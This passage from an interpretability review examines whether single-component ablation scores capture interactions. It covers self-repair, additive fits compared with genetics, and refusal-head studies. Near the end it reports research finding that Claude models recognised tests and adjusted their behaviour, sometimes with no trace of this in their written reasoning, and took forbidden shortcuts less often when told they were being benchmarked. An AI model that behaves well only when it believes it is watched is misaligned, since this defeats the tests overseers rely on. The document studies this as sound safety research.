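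The researchers also pruned half of all attention heads. When the pruned heads included unusually many important retrieval heads, larger models repaired less of the damage. Typical random selections showed no consistent trend with model size. Both kinds of compression left the copy-suppression heads intact, so a method that also damaged those heads could give different results.

A test on a small model may therefore make compression look safer than it would be for a larger one. If the same trend holds beyond this task, it helps importance scores, because ablating a head hides less of its direct contribution in a large model than in a small one.

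### Differences due to the ablation and real disagreements

Some of the conflicting results come from the choice of ablation. Switching from zero to mean ablation raised the AUC for finding the IOI backups from 0.603 to 0.753 for single-head scores, and from 0.941 to 0.974 for conditional co-ablation. Intact-state scores therefore did poorly in the main comparison partly because zeros are poor replacement values. Mean ablation is also uneven across heads. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it gives head 9.6 a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, and head 9.9 on 8%.

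The choice of ablation may also affect how much repair researchers report. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, while the figures from Gupta and colleagues imply about 32% in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers during factual recall and tracked the top answer's logit, whereas Gupta and colleagues ablated selected heads on the IOI task and tracked a logit difference. Given these differences, the two figures do not show that the models differ in their capacity for repair.

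Disagreements about heads with small responses are no more informative. For example, head 10.10 has a slightly negative slope in one study and no clear change in the other. When Ahmad and colleagues chose a different reference run, they found that all ten later heads followed their law, including the three that otherwise did not.

The difference between recruiting a dormant backup and releasing an existing response is partly a matter of description. In Gong and colleagues' formula for a perfectly dormant backup, ablating the backup has an effect of (1 − q) × w, which grows linearly from zero as the primary set is gradually weakened. A component can therefore respond linearly even if it was completely dormant in the intact model, and only the starting point of the line shows whether it was idle.

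Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured the average loss from ablating a published IOI backup. The loss was 0.047 in the intact model and rose to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104, when the name movers' outputs were fully removed. As a group, the backups were already contributing in the intact model, and the even increases are evidence against a switch that stays off until the name movers fail.

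Researchers disagree about how much of self-repair consists of reduced opposition. Ahmad and colleagues present reduced opposition as the general explanation, and it fits head 10.7 and the late MLPs in Chinchilla well. It fits heads 10.2 and 10.6 less well, because they already help with the task in the intact model and help more after the removal. In the GPT-2 XL results, the backup response also accounts for more of the repair than released suppression does, although that response is a net figure and may include reduced opposition from components outside the copy-suppression group.

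The other open question is whether a backup's response can be predicted without an ablation. The weights roughly predict which responses will be large, but not their direction. Searching for components that vary together with the name movers finds most of the published backups, but does not show how much each will change. All these methods need a known set of primary components to start from, and Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem.

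## Does a good additive fit show that components act independently?

An additive fit gives each component one number and predicts the output by adding up the numbers of the components that are on. Good predictions don't show that the components hardly depend on one another, or that backups like those in the IOI circuit are exceptions. Geneticists have argued for decades about whether a good additive fit implies independence. A sum of separate gene effects accounts for most of the genetic variance in many traits, even though genes act through pathways in which each step depends on others.

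### Why most genetic variance is additive

Some of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and so every combination of genes, while non-identical twins share half their genes on average and far fewer of the combinations. If gene effects add and both kinds of twin share their surroundings equally, the correlation between identical twins should be twice the correlation between non-identical twins. Interactions between genes would make the ratio larger, and the effects of a shared home would make it smaller. Hill and colleagues collected results on 86 traits from one Australian laboratory, and the average correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical twins. Gene interactions and shared homes could be cancelling each other out, but Hill and colleagues thought such an exact cancellation unlikely.

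A trait's genetic variance can be mostly additive even when its genes interact. About 80% of the genetic variance in fruit fly bristle number is additive, but detailed laboratory work has found substantial epistasis (interaction between genes).

Hill and colleagues explained this by calculating the additive share for several kinds of gene action and several assumptions about how common each version of a gene is. In the last column, one version of each gene is usually rare, as expected in a population of 1,000 where mutations appear occasionally and spread or vanish by chance.

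| Gene action | Both versions equally common | Every frequency equally likely | One version usually rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gene, complete dominance | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Two genes, either suffices | 27% | 56% | 75% |
| Two genes, both needed | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| 100 genes, any one suffices | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When one version of a gene is rare, almost nobody carries two copies of it, so nearly everyone has one of two genotypes, and a straight line can always pass through two points. Hill and colleagues also found that the frequencies that make the additive share small tend to make the total variance small, so those genes contribute little to the variance summed over the whole genome. The last row is an exception, but they point out that a trait built that way would not produce the resemblance between siblings that geneticists observe.

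### The redundant pair at different rates

The redundant pair of components shows how this works. Suppose each component is on with probability p, independently of the other, and let q = 1 − p. The output is 0 only when both are off, which has probability q², so

total variance = q²(1 − q²)

Switching A on changes the output only if B is off, so A's average effect is q. An on-off variable has a variance of pq, and each component therefore contributes q² × pq. For the two together,

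additive variance = 2pq³

additive share = 2pq³ / [q²(1 − q²)] = 2q / (1 + q)

The last step uses 1 − q² = p(1 + q). The remaining variance, p²q², comes from the interaction.

| Probability that each component is on | Additive variance | Interaction variance | Additive share, redundant pair | Additive share, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.008 | 95% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 67% | 67% |
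| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 18% | 95% |

The redundant pair's interaction is +1 in every row. But when both components are usually off, they are rarely on together, so their redundancy seldom affects the output and their effects look additive.

The table also shows why additive variance tends to dominate in genetics. The redundant pair's additive share is lowest at p = 0.9, but its total variance there is only 0.01, compared with 0.15 at p = 0.1. If the two components' probabilities vary independently and every value is equally likely, 80% of the pooled variance is additive for both kinds of pair.

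That average does not carry over to neural networks. In their general argument, Hill and colleagues assume that high and low frequencies are equally common. In an ordinary language model every component is on, so a researcher who ablates a few at a time works near p = 0.9 or above. At that end of the table, links in a chain look almost perfectly additive, and a pair of backups produces almost no variance.

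### Other codings that fit well

Huang and Mackay argue that additive variance is large partly because geneticists fit additive effects first and assign only the remaining variance to dominance and interaction. They reversed the order to show how much this matters.

For a single gene with versions A and a, the usual coding counts copies of A, giving 0, 1 or 2. Huang and Mackay's alternative gives 0 to individuals with no copy of A and 2 to everyone else, which describes complete dominance. When both versions are equally common, the usual coding captures two thirds of the variance of a completely dominant gene, and the alternative captures the same share for a perfectly additive gene. The shares are equal because each is the squared correlation between the two codings.

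The argument applies directly to components. Instead of adding up two separate effects, one could fit a single variable that is 1 if at least one of the two components is on. With each component on half the time, the results are:

| What the components actually do | Variance captured by adding separate effects | Variance captured by "at least one is on" |
|---|---|---|
| Their equal effects add | 100% | 67% |
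| Either one suffices | 67% | 100% |

Someone who found that separate effects captured 67% might conclude that the components mostly act independently, but the same reasoning would lead someone who started with the other variable and got 67% to conclude that they are mostly redundant.

The pattern also held for traits affected by many genes. Huang and Mackay simulated traits in 5,000 people, each controlled by 1,000 genes whose effects were purely additive, purely dominant or purely interacting. They fitted each data set with an additive, a dominance and an interaction coding. Every coding almost always captured more than 40% of the genetic variance, whichever kind of gene action produced the trait. They also analysed the heights of 5,497 people, using deliberately naive assumptions. One coding treated the rarer version of every gene as recessive, and another paired genetic markers at random.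 By their estimates, both codings accounted for a substantial part of the variation in height, and for more of it than the additive coding did.

Huang and Mackay do not recommend their codings for practical use. In the simulations, the additive coding tended to capture the most variance when the assumed gene action was wrong, probably because it does not require guessing which version of a gene is dominant or which genes interact. It is therefore a good default for prediction. They also accept that additive variance predicts how a herd will respond to selection.

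The two sides therefore agree on most of the mathematics. Hill and colleagues state that additive variance is compatible with interacting genes. Huang and Mackay mainly object to people who go further, for example by inferring from a small gap between total and additive variance in yeast that there is little epistasis. The two sides differ in what they want to predict. Hill and colleagues advise breeders to keep selecting on additive variation and expect interactions to be hard to detect. Huang and Mackay also want to predict whether a particular person will develop a disease, which can depend on a specific combination of genes. They say that finding out how genes act requires identifying and testing them, for example by editing them in a known genetic background.

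### Additive variance that comes from interactions

Interactions can also change the additive variance itself. Monnahan and Kelly (2015), in *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, measured this in the yellow monkeyflower. They bred almost identical plants that differed at one or two of seven chromosome regions. For 11 pairs of regions, they grew all nine genotype combinations and measured three flower dimensions and days to flowering. All four traits showed clear epistasis, and the interactions were typically about as large as the effects of single regions.

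They then calculated the variance that these regions would produce in 200 imaginary populations with different frequencies. On average, 60% to 80% of the genetic variance was additive, depending on the trait. They repeated the calculation without epistasis, using only the effects of single regions measured in the standard background. Including epistasis raised the additive variance from 0.08 to 0.14 for the length of the pistil, the female part of the flower, and lowered it from 0.29 to 0.23 for flower width.

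The exact shares are uncertain. Noise inflates squared estimates, and before Monnahan and Kelly corrected for this, the additive shares were only 47% to 59%. They also assumed that the ten unmeasured pairs of regions did not interact and that there were no interactions among three or more regions. If those interactions exist, the shares could be different.

The redundant pair is an extreme case of the same effect. Removing either component from the intact state changes nothing, so a calculation based on single effects predicts no variance. But when each component is on half the time, the actual variance is 0.1875, and two thirds of it is additive. The interaction produces all of that additive variance. A high additive share therefore doesn't mean that single ablations of the intact model would show the same effects.

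### Predicting random ablations

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression), which fits an additive model directly to a network. COAR ablates a random set of components, records the output for one input, and repeats this tens of thousands of times with different sets. It then uses linear regression to give each component a score, so that the sum of the intact components' scores best predicts the output.

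They tested COAR mainly on image classifiers. The components were filters in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and rows of the weight matrices in ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The output was the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for a wrong class. They set ablated components to zero and measured how well the scores predicted the results of new random ablations. For comparison, they ran the same test on scores from removing one component at a time.

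| Network | Components | Share ablated during fitting | COAR, same share ablated | COAR, larger share ablated | Single-ablation scores, same share ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.68 (at 15%) | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.48 (at 10%) | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.58 (at 10%) | 0.65 |

(The last three columns give correlations between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over inputs.)

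COAR's scores predict the effects of joint ablations better than single-ablation scores do, especially in ResNet-50. This makes sense because COAR measures each component's average effect while about 5% or 10% of the network is ablated, as in the test, whereas single ablations measure the effect with the rest of the network intact.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong form for a network full of nonlinear interactions, and they present its accuracy as an empirical finding. That accuracy is useful, but squaring the correlations gives 0.55, 0.42 and 0.58, so a sum of scores leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained. Some of the remainder must be estimation error, particularly for ViT-B/16, where the regression estimates 82,944 scores from 200,000 ablations. The rest comes from interactions. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so it would be just as high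 if every predicted change were half the true size.

Shah and colleagues say that accuracy declines gracefully as more components are ablated, using ResNet-18 as an example. The decline is steeper in the other two networks. For ResNet-50, the squared correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.23 when the ablated share rises from 5% to 10%. Shah and colleagues suggest that a linear form may be too simple and that decision trees might work better.

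The scores were still good enough for choosing which components to remove. Removing three of ResNet-50's filters corrected its label for one image from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on data in which half of the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square. The network then tended to label anything with the square as an aeroplane, and its accuracy on images with the square was 37%. Removing 25 filters raised this to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point.

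These edits don't show that the filters act independently. The researchers used the additive fit to pick candidates and then tested the edited network, so the fit only had to rank filters well enough to pick good ones. The edits also removed far fewer filters than the random ablations, which removed about 1,136 at a time in ResNet-50.

### Fitting the interactions as well

Another approach is to fit interactions alongside separate effects and see how much they improve the fit. *SPEX* describes a way to do this for about 1,000 inputs, where earlier methods could handle only about 20. The method uses the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which has one coefficient for every possible set of inputs. If only a few of these coefficients are large, techniques from error-correcting codes can find them without measuring every combination.

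*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the inputs are words. The researchers changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that it had a clear right answer, but GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time. A standard method that scores each word separately attributed the errors to individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. Using SPEX, the researchers found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When they replaced all four with synonyms, the model almost always answered correctly.

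ProxySPEX, the later method that Butler and colleagues applied to attention heads, needs about a tenth as many runs of the model. It fits decision trees to the sampled outputs one after another, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and then calculates the interaction coefficients exactly from the trees. The method assumes that large groups interact mainly where smaller groups within them do, and this assumption held up well in two tasks. When Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions and dropped one input at a time, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest interactions. The method does worse when a group interacts but the smaller groups within it have no such effects, as with Ghorbani and Zou's two neurons whose help and harm can cancel out.

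To see whether interactions matter in practice, Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to prune heads from Llama 3.1 8B. The task was a set of multiple-choice questions on American history. They considered three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32) and measured accuracy on 120 questions for 5,000 random combinations of heads. They then used three methods to choose which heads to keep:

- an additive fit that sets small effects to zero, known as the LASSO
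- ProxySPEX, which also includes interactions
- the best of 5,000 random choices of the same size

ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy on 111 new questions for every group of layers and number of heads kept. Butler, Kang and colleagues also report that pruning with ProxySPEX can improve performance on the task. With only 111 questions, one answer changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so small differences between methods mean little. Still, the consistent advantage suggests that the additive fit missed interactions that affect which heads can be removed without hurting performance.

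The same coefficients show how much of the variance is additive. Because the random combinations include each head half the time, the squared coefficients add up to the variance, and the squares for single heads add up to its additive part. By this measure, the early layers were mostly additive, and the interactions that grow with depth were mostly between heads in the same layer.

Some of this interaction may come from the method, which scales up a layer's remaining heads to compensate for the missing ones. If half of a layer's heads are missing, the output of each remaining head doubles. A head's contribution therefore depends on how many others in its layer are present, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. Accuracy also counts each answer as either right or wrong, and this threshold can create interactions too. The scaling and the threshold apply at every depth, so neither by itself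 explains why interactions increase in later layers, but they make it hard to attribute the shares to the model alone.

### Random ablations and chosen ones

An additive fit can predict well without describing how the components work, as a small made-up network shows. The network has four components, a redundant pair and a dependent pair, so no component acts independently. Its score is the sum of the two pairs' outputs.

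Suppose a researcher fits a sum of separate effects to random ablations in which each component is on 90% of the time. The fit captures 90% of the variance, because most of the variance comes from the dependent pair, which looks additive at this rate, while the redundant pair's contribution hardly varies. The fitted scores are 0.1 for each redundant component and 0.9 for each dependent one.

Within the sampled range, this is a good model. New ablations drawn in the same way will have a correlation of 0.95 with its predictions. If the researcher instead switches off half of the components at random, the correlation falls to 0.64. The fit does worst when someone deliberately removes a pair:

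| Components removed | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both redundant components | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both dependent components | 1.8 | 1 |

Only 1% of the random ablations removed both redundant components, so these cases had little influence on the fit. Researchers who build or remove circuits choose components because they are related, so they are likely to encounter errors like these more often than in a random test.

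GPT-2 small shows the same contrast between random and chosen sets. Gong and colleagues compared the loss from ablating several heads at once to the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone. The two were about equal for random sets of heads but very different for the name movers and their backups combined.

The losses from ablating the three name movers one at a time add up to 0.30, almost the same as the 0.28 lost when all three are ablated together. This near-match holds only while the backup heads are active, so it does not show that the name movers are independent or of minor importance.

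Additive predictions can also be too high. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines groups of heads that pass information to one another, including one that helps models continue a repeated sequence. It reports separate ablations of that group's five main induction heads, the rest of the group, and the whole group. In the four models where ablating the five heads alone mattered, the effects of ablating the two parts summed to well over the effect of ablating the whole group. In GPT-2 large, by contrast, ablating the five heads removed only 3.6% of the model's benefit from repetition.

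### From prediction to mechanism

A large network can contain strong interactions even when an additive model fits almost perfectly, because one pair of components contributes so little to the total variance. Suppose 94 heads each add 1 to the score independently, and two more are redundant, together adding 1 if either or both are on. If every head is on half the time, the additive model explains 99.7% of the variance, and only the remaining 0.3% shows that two of the heads back each other up.

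The size of a statistical term also does not show whether later layers use it. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) tests this by subtracting terms from the model's activations. For tasks with three input variables, A, B and C, it splits the activations at the last token into an average, a part for each variable, and parts for their interactions. Subtracting the interaction between B and C, or between C and A, barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top three. Subtracting the interaction between A and B changed performance drastically at layer 15, as did subtracting the three-way interaction at layer 18. These are interactions between inputs, but the test would also work for interactions between components.

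A researcher who has only an additive fit can test for interactions by repeating it at several ablation rates. If components act independently, their scores should stay the same. A redundant component's score is 1 − p, where p is the share of components kept, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the share ablated goes from 10% to half. A dependent component's score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over the same range. A high correlation at a single rate can hide these interactions.

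Stable scores are weaker evidence of independence, because opposite interactions can cancel. If a component is redundant with one partner and depends on another, its average effect is p + (1 − p), where p is the probability that each partner is removed, so the score is 1 at every removal rate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both kinds of relationship in the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads and some of the name movers have backups. Ruling out such cases requires removing suspected partners together and comparing the drop in performance with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

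## Tests on components tied to safety behaviour

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have looked for the heads and neurons that cause refusal. The IOI task has an obvious pair of tokens to compare, but refusal does not, because a model can refuse in many ways. Researchers often use a direction in the residual stream instead. They average the model's activations over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and measure how far each component pushes the stream along the resulting direction.

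### Scoring heads and neurons for refusal

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used 51 pairs of prompts in which a small change of wording makes a harmless request harmful. They scored three kinds of component in six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

- *Harmful detection heads* attend more to the changed word when it is harmful. The score is the average increase in attention from the last token of the prompt.
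- *Refusal heads* write along a refusal direction, d, while the model is producing a refusal. To find d, the researchers took the average residual stream during refusals and subtracted the average during answers to the harmless versions.
- *Safety neurons* are MLP neurons that write along the same direction.

For the last two kinds,

score = average over refusals of (component's output · d)

where the dot stands for the product that measures how far one vector points along another. The researchers kept the top 3% of heads on each score and the top 1% of neurons. The choice was fairly stable. When they repeated it on random samples of 80% of the prompt pairs, the average overlap between the resulting sets was 79% to 97% for refusal heads and 72% to 91% for safety neurons, depending on the model.

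These scores come from runs without ablation. Two heads that write the same vector get the same high score, even if later layers need only one of them. A head that matters only because it changes where later heads attend may score close to zero, as induction head 5.5 did when researchers scored it by denoising.

Taking the highest-scoring components is a simple form of greedy selection, which picks whatever looks best at each step and never reconsiders. Rescoring the remaining components after each choice is more careful, but it can still miss joint effects. Suppose a behaviour has a strength of 1, of which component C supplies 0.3 and either A or B can supply the other 0.7. Single ablations give C a score of 0.3 and give A and B zero, so a researcher who wants the two most important components picks C first. With C removed, A and B still score zero, so the scores give no reason to choose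 either, even though removing both would reduce the behaviour by 0.7, more than twice the effect of removing C.

### Heads selected for conversation and for tool use

A component's score for refusal also depends on how the request reaches the model. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act through tools, for example by sending an email. All eight refused less often with tools. The refusal rate fell from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B and from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Showing the models the tools lowered refusal by 6 to 39 percentage points even when they were told to answer in prose.

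The models still represented the harm. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation also separated them in the tool setting, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But different neurons contributed to the signal in each setting. The rank correlations between neurons' contributions were only 0.11 to 0.45 across settings, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 in seven of the models across two halves of the requests from the same setting.

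To test whether these differences affect the signal, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much more each neuron in four late layers wrote along a shared harm direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Calling this its contribution, they ranked the neurons by

q = |contribution with tools| − |contribution in conversation|

The researchers chose the neurons with the highest q as the set for tool use and those with the lowest as the set for conversation. They replaced each set's activity with its average on harmless requests and measured how far the harm signal fell. For comparison, they did the same to a random set matched by layer and size of contribution. They repeated the procedure with attention heads, choosing 4 or 16 of the 64 to 256 heads in the same layers.

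The table covers the seven dense models, which run every neuron on every token. The eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, is a mixture of experts and did not show the same pattern.

| | Neurons | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of each kind | 56 | 28 |
| The other setting's set mattered more | 0 | 8 |
| The matched random set mattered more | 0 | 6 |

The neuron result is strong, although two of the differences between settings were too small to distinguish from zero when the sets contained only 200 neurons. The head result is a reason for caution about rankings, because in more than a quarter of cases the heads selected for a setting mattered less there than the heads selected for the other setting. The selected heads mattered less than random heads in six cases, all with sets of four heads. Each random comparison used only one randomly drawn set, and the study's confidence intervals account for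 variation between requests but not between random draws.

Interactions between heads could cause the reversals. Rodríguez and colleagues note that other heads may partly compensate for the missing ones, as in self-repair. However, the ranking formula could produce reversals even if the heads' effects were additive. Suppose one head contributes 3 with tools and 1 in conversation, while another contributes 6 with tools and 9 in conversation. The first has a q of +2 and goes into the tool set, while the second has a q of −3 and goes into the conversation set. But removing the second head does twice as much damage in the tool setting as removing the first. The formula also ignores the direction of a contribution, so a set may contain heads that push the signal in opposite directions, and removing them together may have little effect.

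The experiment compares one set's effect across two kinds of prompt, so it shows that the effect depends on the prompt. It cannot show whether one set's effect depends on the other set, because the researchers did not remove both together. They had already measured each set's effect alone in both settings, so they needed only one more ablation per setting, removing both sets, to calculate the interaction.

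The tests also measured effects on the harm signal rather than on refusal. At the same level of harm signal, the models refused more readily in conversation. Among the third of requests with the weakest signal, the gap in refusal rates was 43 to 98 percentage points. Refusal therefore depends on more than the harm signal, and a head could have a large effect on the signal but little effect on what the model does.

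Refusal may survive the removal of its highest-scoring attention heads because other heads can compensate. However, Chu and colleagues found that removing high-scoring heads and neurons together weakened refusal in their models.

### From detection heads to refusal heads

Chu and colleagues also tested whether refusal heads use information from detection heads. They swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and harmless versions of a prompt, and measured how far the refusal heads' contribution moved from its value in one version toward its value in the other. Putting harmless outputs into the harmful run is called noising, and the reverse is called denoising.

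| Model | Noising, share of gap | Denoising, share of gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% | +17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% | +35.2 |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% | +36.0 |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% | +20.2 |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% | +40.3 |

The effects in both directions are evidence of a pathway from detection to refusal, as the researchers say. The last column, which is not in the study, is the denoising effect minus the noising effect. As with name mover 9.9, a positive difference suggests redundancy. All six differences are positive, so the refusal heads probably also receive information about harm by other routes. The contrast is most extreme in LLaMA 3, where noising alone would suggest that the detection heads hardly matter to the refusal heads, but supplying the detection heads' signal to a harmless prompt closes almost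 a fifth of the gap. Chu and colleagues suggest that the pathway in LLaMA 3 is more diffuse or partly bypassed.

### Using the scores to strengthen refusal

The same study used its scores to make models safer without retraining them. The researchers doubled the outputs of the selected heads and, in some models, multiplied those of the safety neurons by 1.5. They tested the edited models on harmful requests that included adversarial text generated specifically against the edited versions. Llama Guard, an automated judge, classified each response as safe or unsafe.

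The average safety rate rose from 43% to about 70%. LLaMA 3 went from 77% to 98%, while Guanaco, the weakest model, went only from 10% to 18%. The researchers report an average accuracy loss of 1.7% on four ordinary benchmarks, but their figures for individual models imply about 2 percentage points. Five of the six models also refused more often after the edit when given 1,000 harmless prompts that look risky. Mistral's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, though Chu and colleagues call the increases modest.

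Scores measured one component at a time were therefore good enough to find useful places to intervene, but they did not reliably predict what happens when several groups change at once. The next table shows safety rates under a second automated attack, with each group amplified alone and in combination.

| Amplified | LLaMA 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
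| Nothing | 14% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| Detection heads | 37% | 79% | 26% | 17% | 4% | 50% |
| Refusal heads | 54% | 57% | 16% | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| Safety neurons | 23% | 44% | 12% | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Both kinds of head | 89% | 92% | 48% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
| All three groups | 27% | 99% | 68% | 71% | 43% | 29% |

Adding the separate gains from the two kinds of head gives a predicted rate of 77% for LLaMA 3 and 33% for Mistral, but the measured rates are 89% and 48%. For LLaMA 2, the predicted rate is 126%. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, some of the differences between predicted and measured rates come from the limits of the scale.

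Two results in the table cannot be effects of scale, because the effect changes sign in each. In Qwen3, amplifying the refusal heads alone raises the safety rate by 7 points, but amplifying them when the detection heads are already amplified lowers it by 31 points. In LLaMA 3, amplifying the safety neurons alone raises the rate by 9 points, but amplifying them when both kinds of head are already amplified lowers it by 62 points. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation was never more than 4.8 points when the researchers repeated their tests under the first attack with five random seeds. They also varied how many safety neurons they amplified in LLaMA 3 and by how much, with both kinds of head amplified throughout, and the safety rate stayed between 5% and 42% across all nine combinations.

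Amplifying components too much can damage a model's general abilities. In Qwen3, raising the amplification factor for the detection heads from 2 to 3 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70% to 43%. But general damage does not seem to explain the reversal in LLaMA 3, whose MMLU accuracy was 63.3% with both kinds of head amplified and 63.1% with the neurons amplified as well.

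This is the most informative refusal experiment on interactions because it changes groups both separately and together. But it omits two of the eight possible combinations, those that pair the neurons with only one kind of head, so the results don't show whether the reversal in LLaMA 3 comes from the neurons and one kind of head or requires all three groups. The experiment also amplifies components, and interactions between amplified components may differ in size or sign from those between ablated components. The researchers sensibly tested the combinations and used the best one for each model.

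### Steering against signs of a test

Developers also intervene on internal signals in the models they release. One concern is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, good results say little about how it behaves in use. Steering offers a way to check. Researchers find a direction v in the activations that distinguishes tests from realistic situations, subtract some multiple of it while the model runs, and see whether behaviour gets worse:

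steered activation = activation − strength × v

In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing its tests of the model, Anthropic reported that suppressing some of the model's internal signs that it was being tested increased misaligned behaviour in some cases. This suggests that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's good behaviour.

Anthropic continued this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of its *System Card* (April 2026). Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looked for awareness that the model did not express in words and then studied the effect of suppressing it. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this work revealed that Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning.

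In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools looked for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

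cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is sound. A percentage of transcripts measures how often a signal accompanies a choice. Working out what the model would have chosen without the signal requires an intervention.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on the same model that changed the prompt instead of the activations. The task tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, it shows that a cue with almost no effect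 on one version of a model can have a large effect on the next.

Steering results may not transfer between models either. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that steering several open reasoning models towards or away from test awareness significantly affected their safety behaviour, and that the effect differed between models.

### What steering can show about interactions

Subtracting a direction from the residual stream changes the input to every later component at once. This measures the direction's effect relative to a single reference, the intact model, on the chosen prompts. It does not show which components write the signal, which use it, or whether they depend on one another.

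Safety tests are full of danger and wrongdoing, so a direction that distinguishes them from real situations could carry information about these as well as awareness of being tested. Subtracting that direction might then make a model behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. Steering along random directions helps control for general disruption, but does not rule out this possibility.

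Crossing the steering with a cue in the prompt, such as the line about a benchmark, would be a better test. It takes four measurements, like any interaction:

interaction = (change from steering with the cue) − (change from steering without the cue)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs with the cue and 30% without it. If steering raises the rate with the cue to 25% and leaves the rate without it at 30%, steering has probably removed most of the cue's effect. If steering raises both rates by 20 points, the interaction is zero, and the steering direction may just affect misbehaviour in general.

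A lack of change after steering is also ambiguous. The signal may be irrelevant, or the model may represent the same information in a second way. A redundant head can score zero for the same reason. When Anthropic steered only at the model's middle layer in one experiment, the model still sometimes stated that it was being tested, so the suppression was incomplete. Suppressing two candidate directions separately and then together would show whether either can compensate for the other.

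The sign of a steering effect can also be misleading. Researchers often name a direction after the situations in which it is active, but a direction that is active when a model breaks a rule might either help cause the violation or represent that the action is forbidden. In the second case, strengthening it could make the model stop. The effect may also reverse as the strength increases or as other signals change, as it did for the safety neurons in LLaMA 3. Adding and subtracting each direction at several strengths would reveal reversals that depend on strength, but finding those that depend on other signals requires changing those signals too.

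## What a safety claim based on component scores can establish

Researchers use experiments on components to support several kinds of safety claim, such as that certain heads produce refusals, that deleting some neurons removed a dangerous ability, or that nothing in a model would make it deceive its users. Importance scores are much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

| Claim | What single-reference scores support | What would defeat the claim | Tests to add |
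|---|---|---|---|
| These components carry the behaviour | Each has an effect while the rest of the model runs | A substitute outside the set | Ablate everything else; remove parts of the set from the full model |
| Removing them removes the behaviour | Each removal weakens it on the tested prompts | A backup, or an effect that changes sign when several components change | Make the whole edit at once; ablate other components in the edited model; compare with matched random sets |
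| No component carries the behaviour | No single removal changes it | Redundant components that each score zero | Search for the most damaging set; check that the search finds planted mechanisms |
| Activity here signals the behaviour | Very little | A second route that leaves this component inactive | Count missed cases and false alarms on realistic data |
| The finding will hold on new inputs | The average effect on the tested prompts | An effect that depends on the prompt | Repeat with prompts from the intended use and with other replacement values |

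### Several circuits that pass the same test

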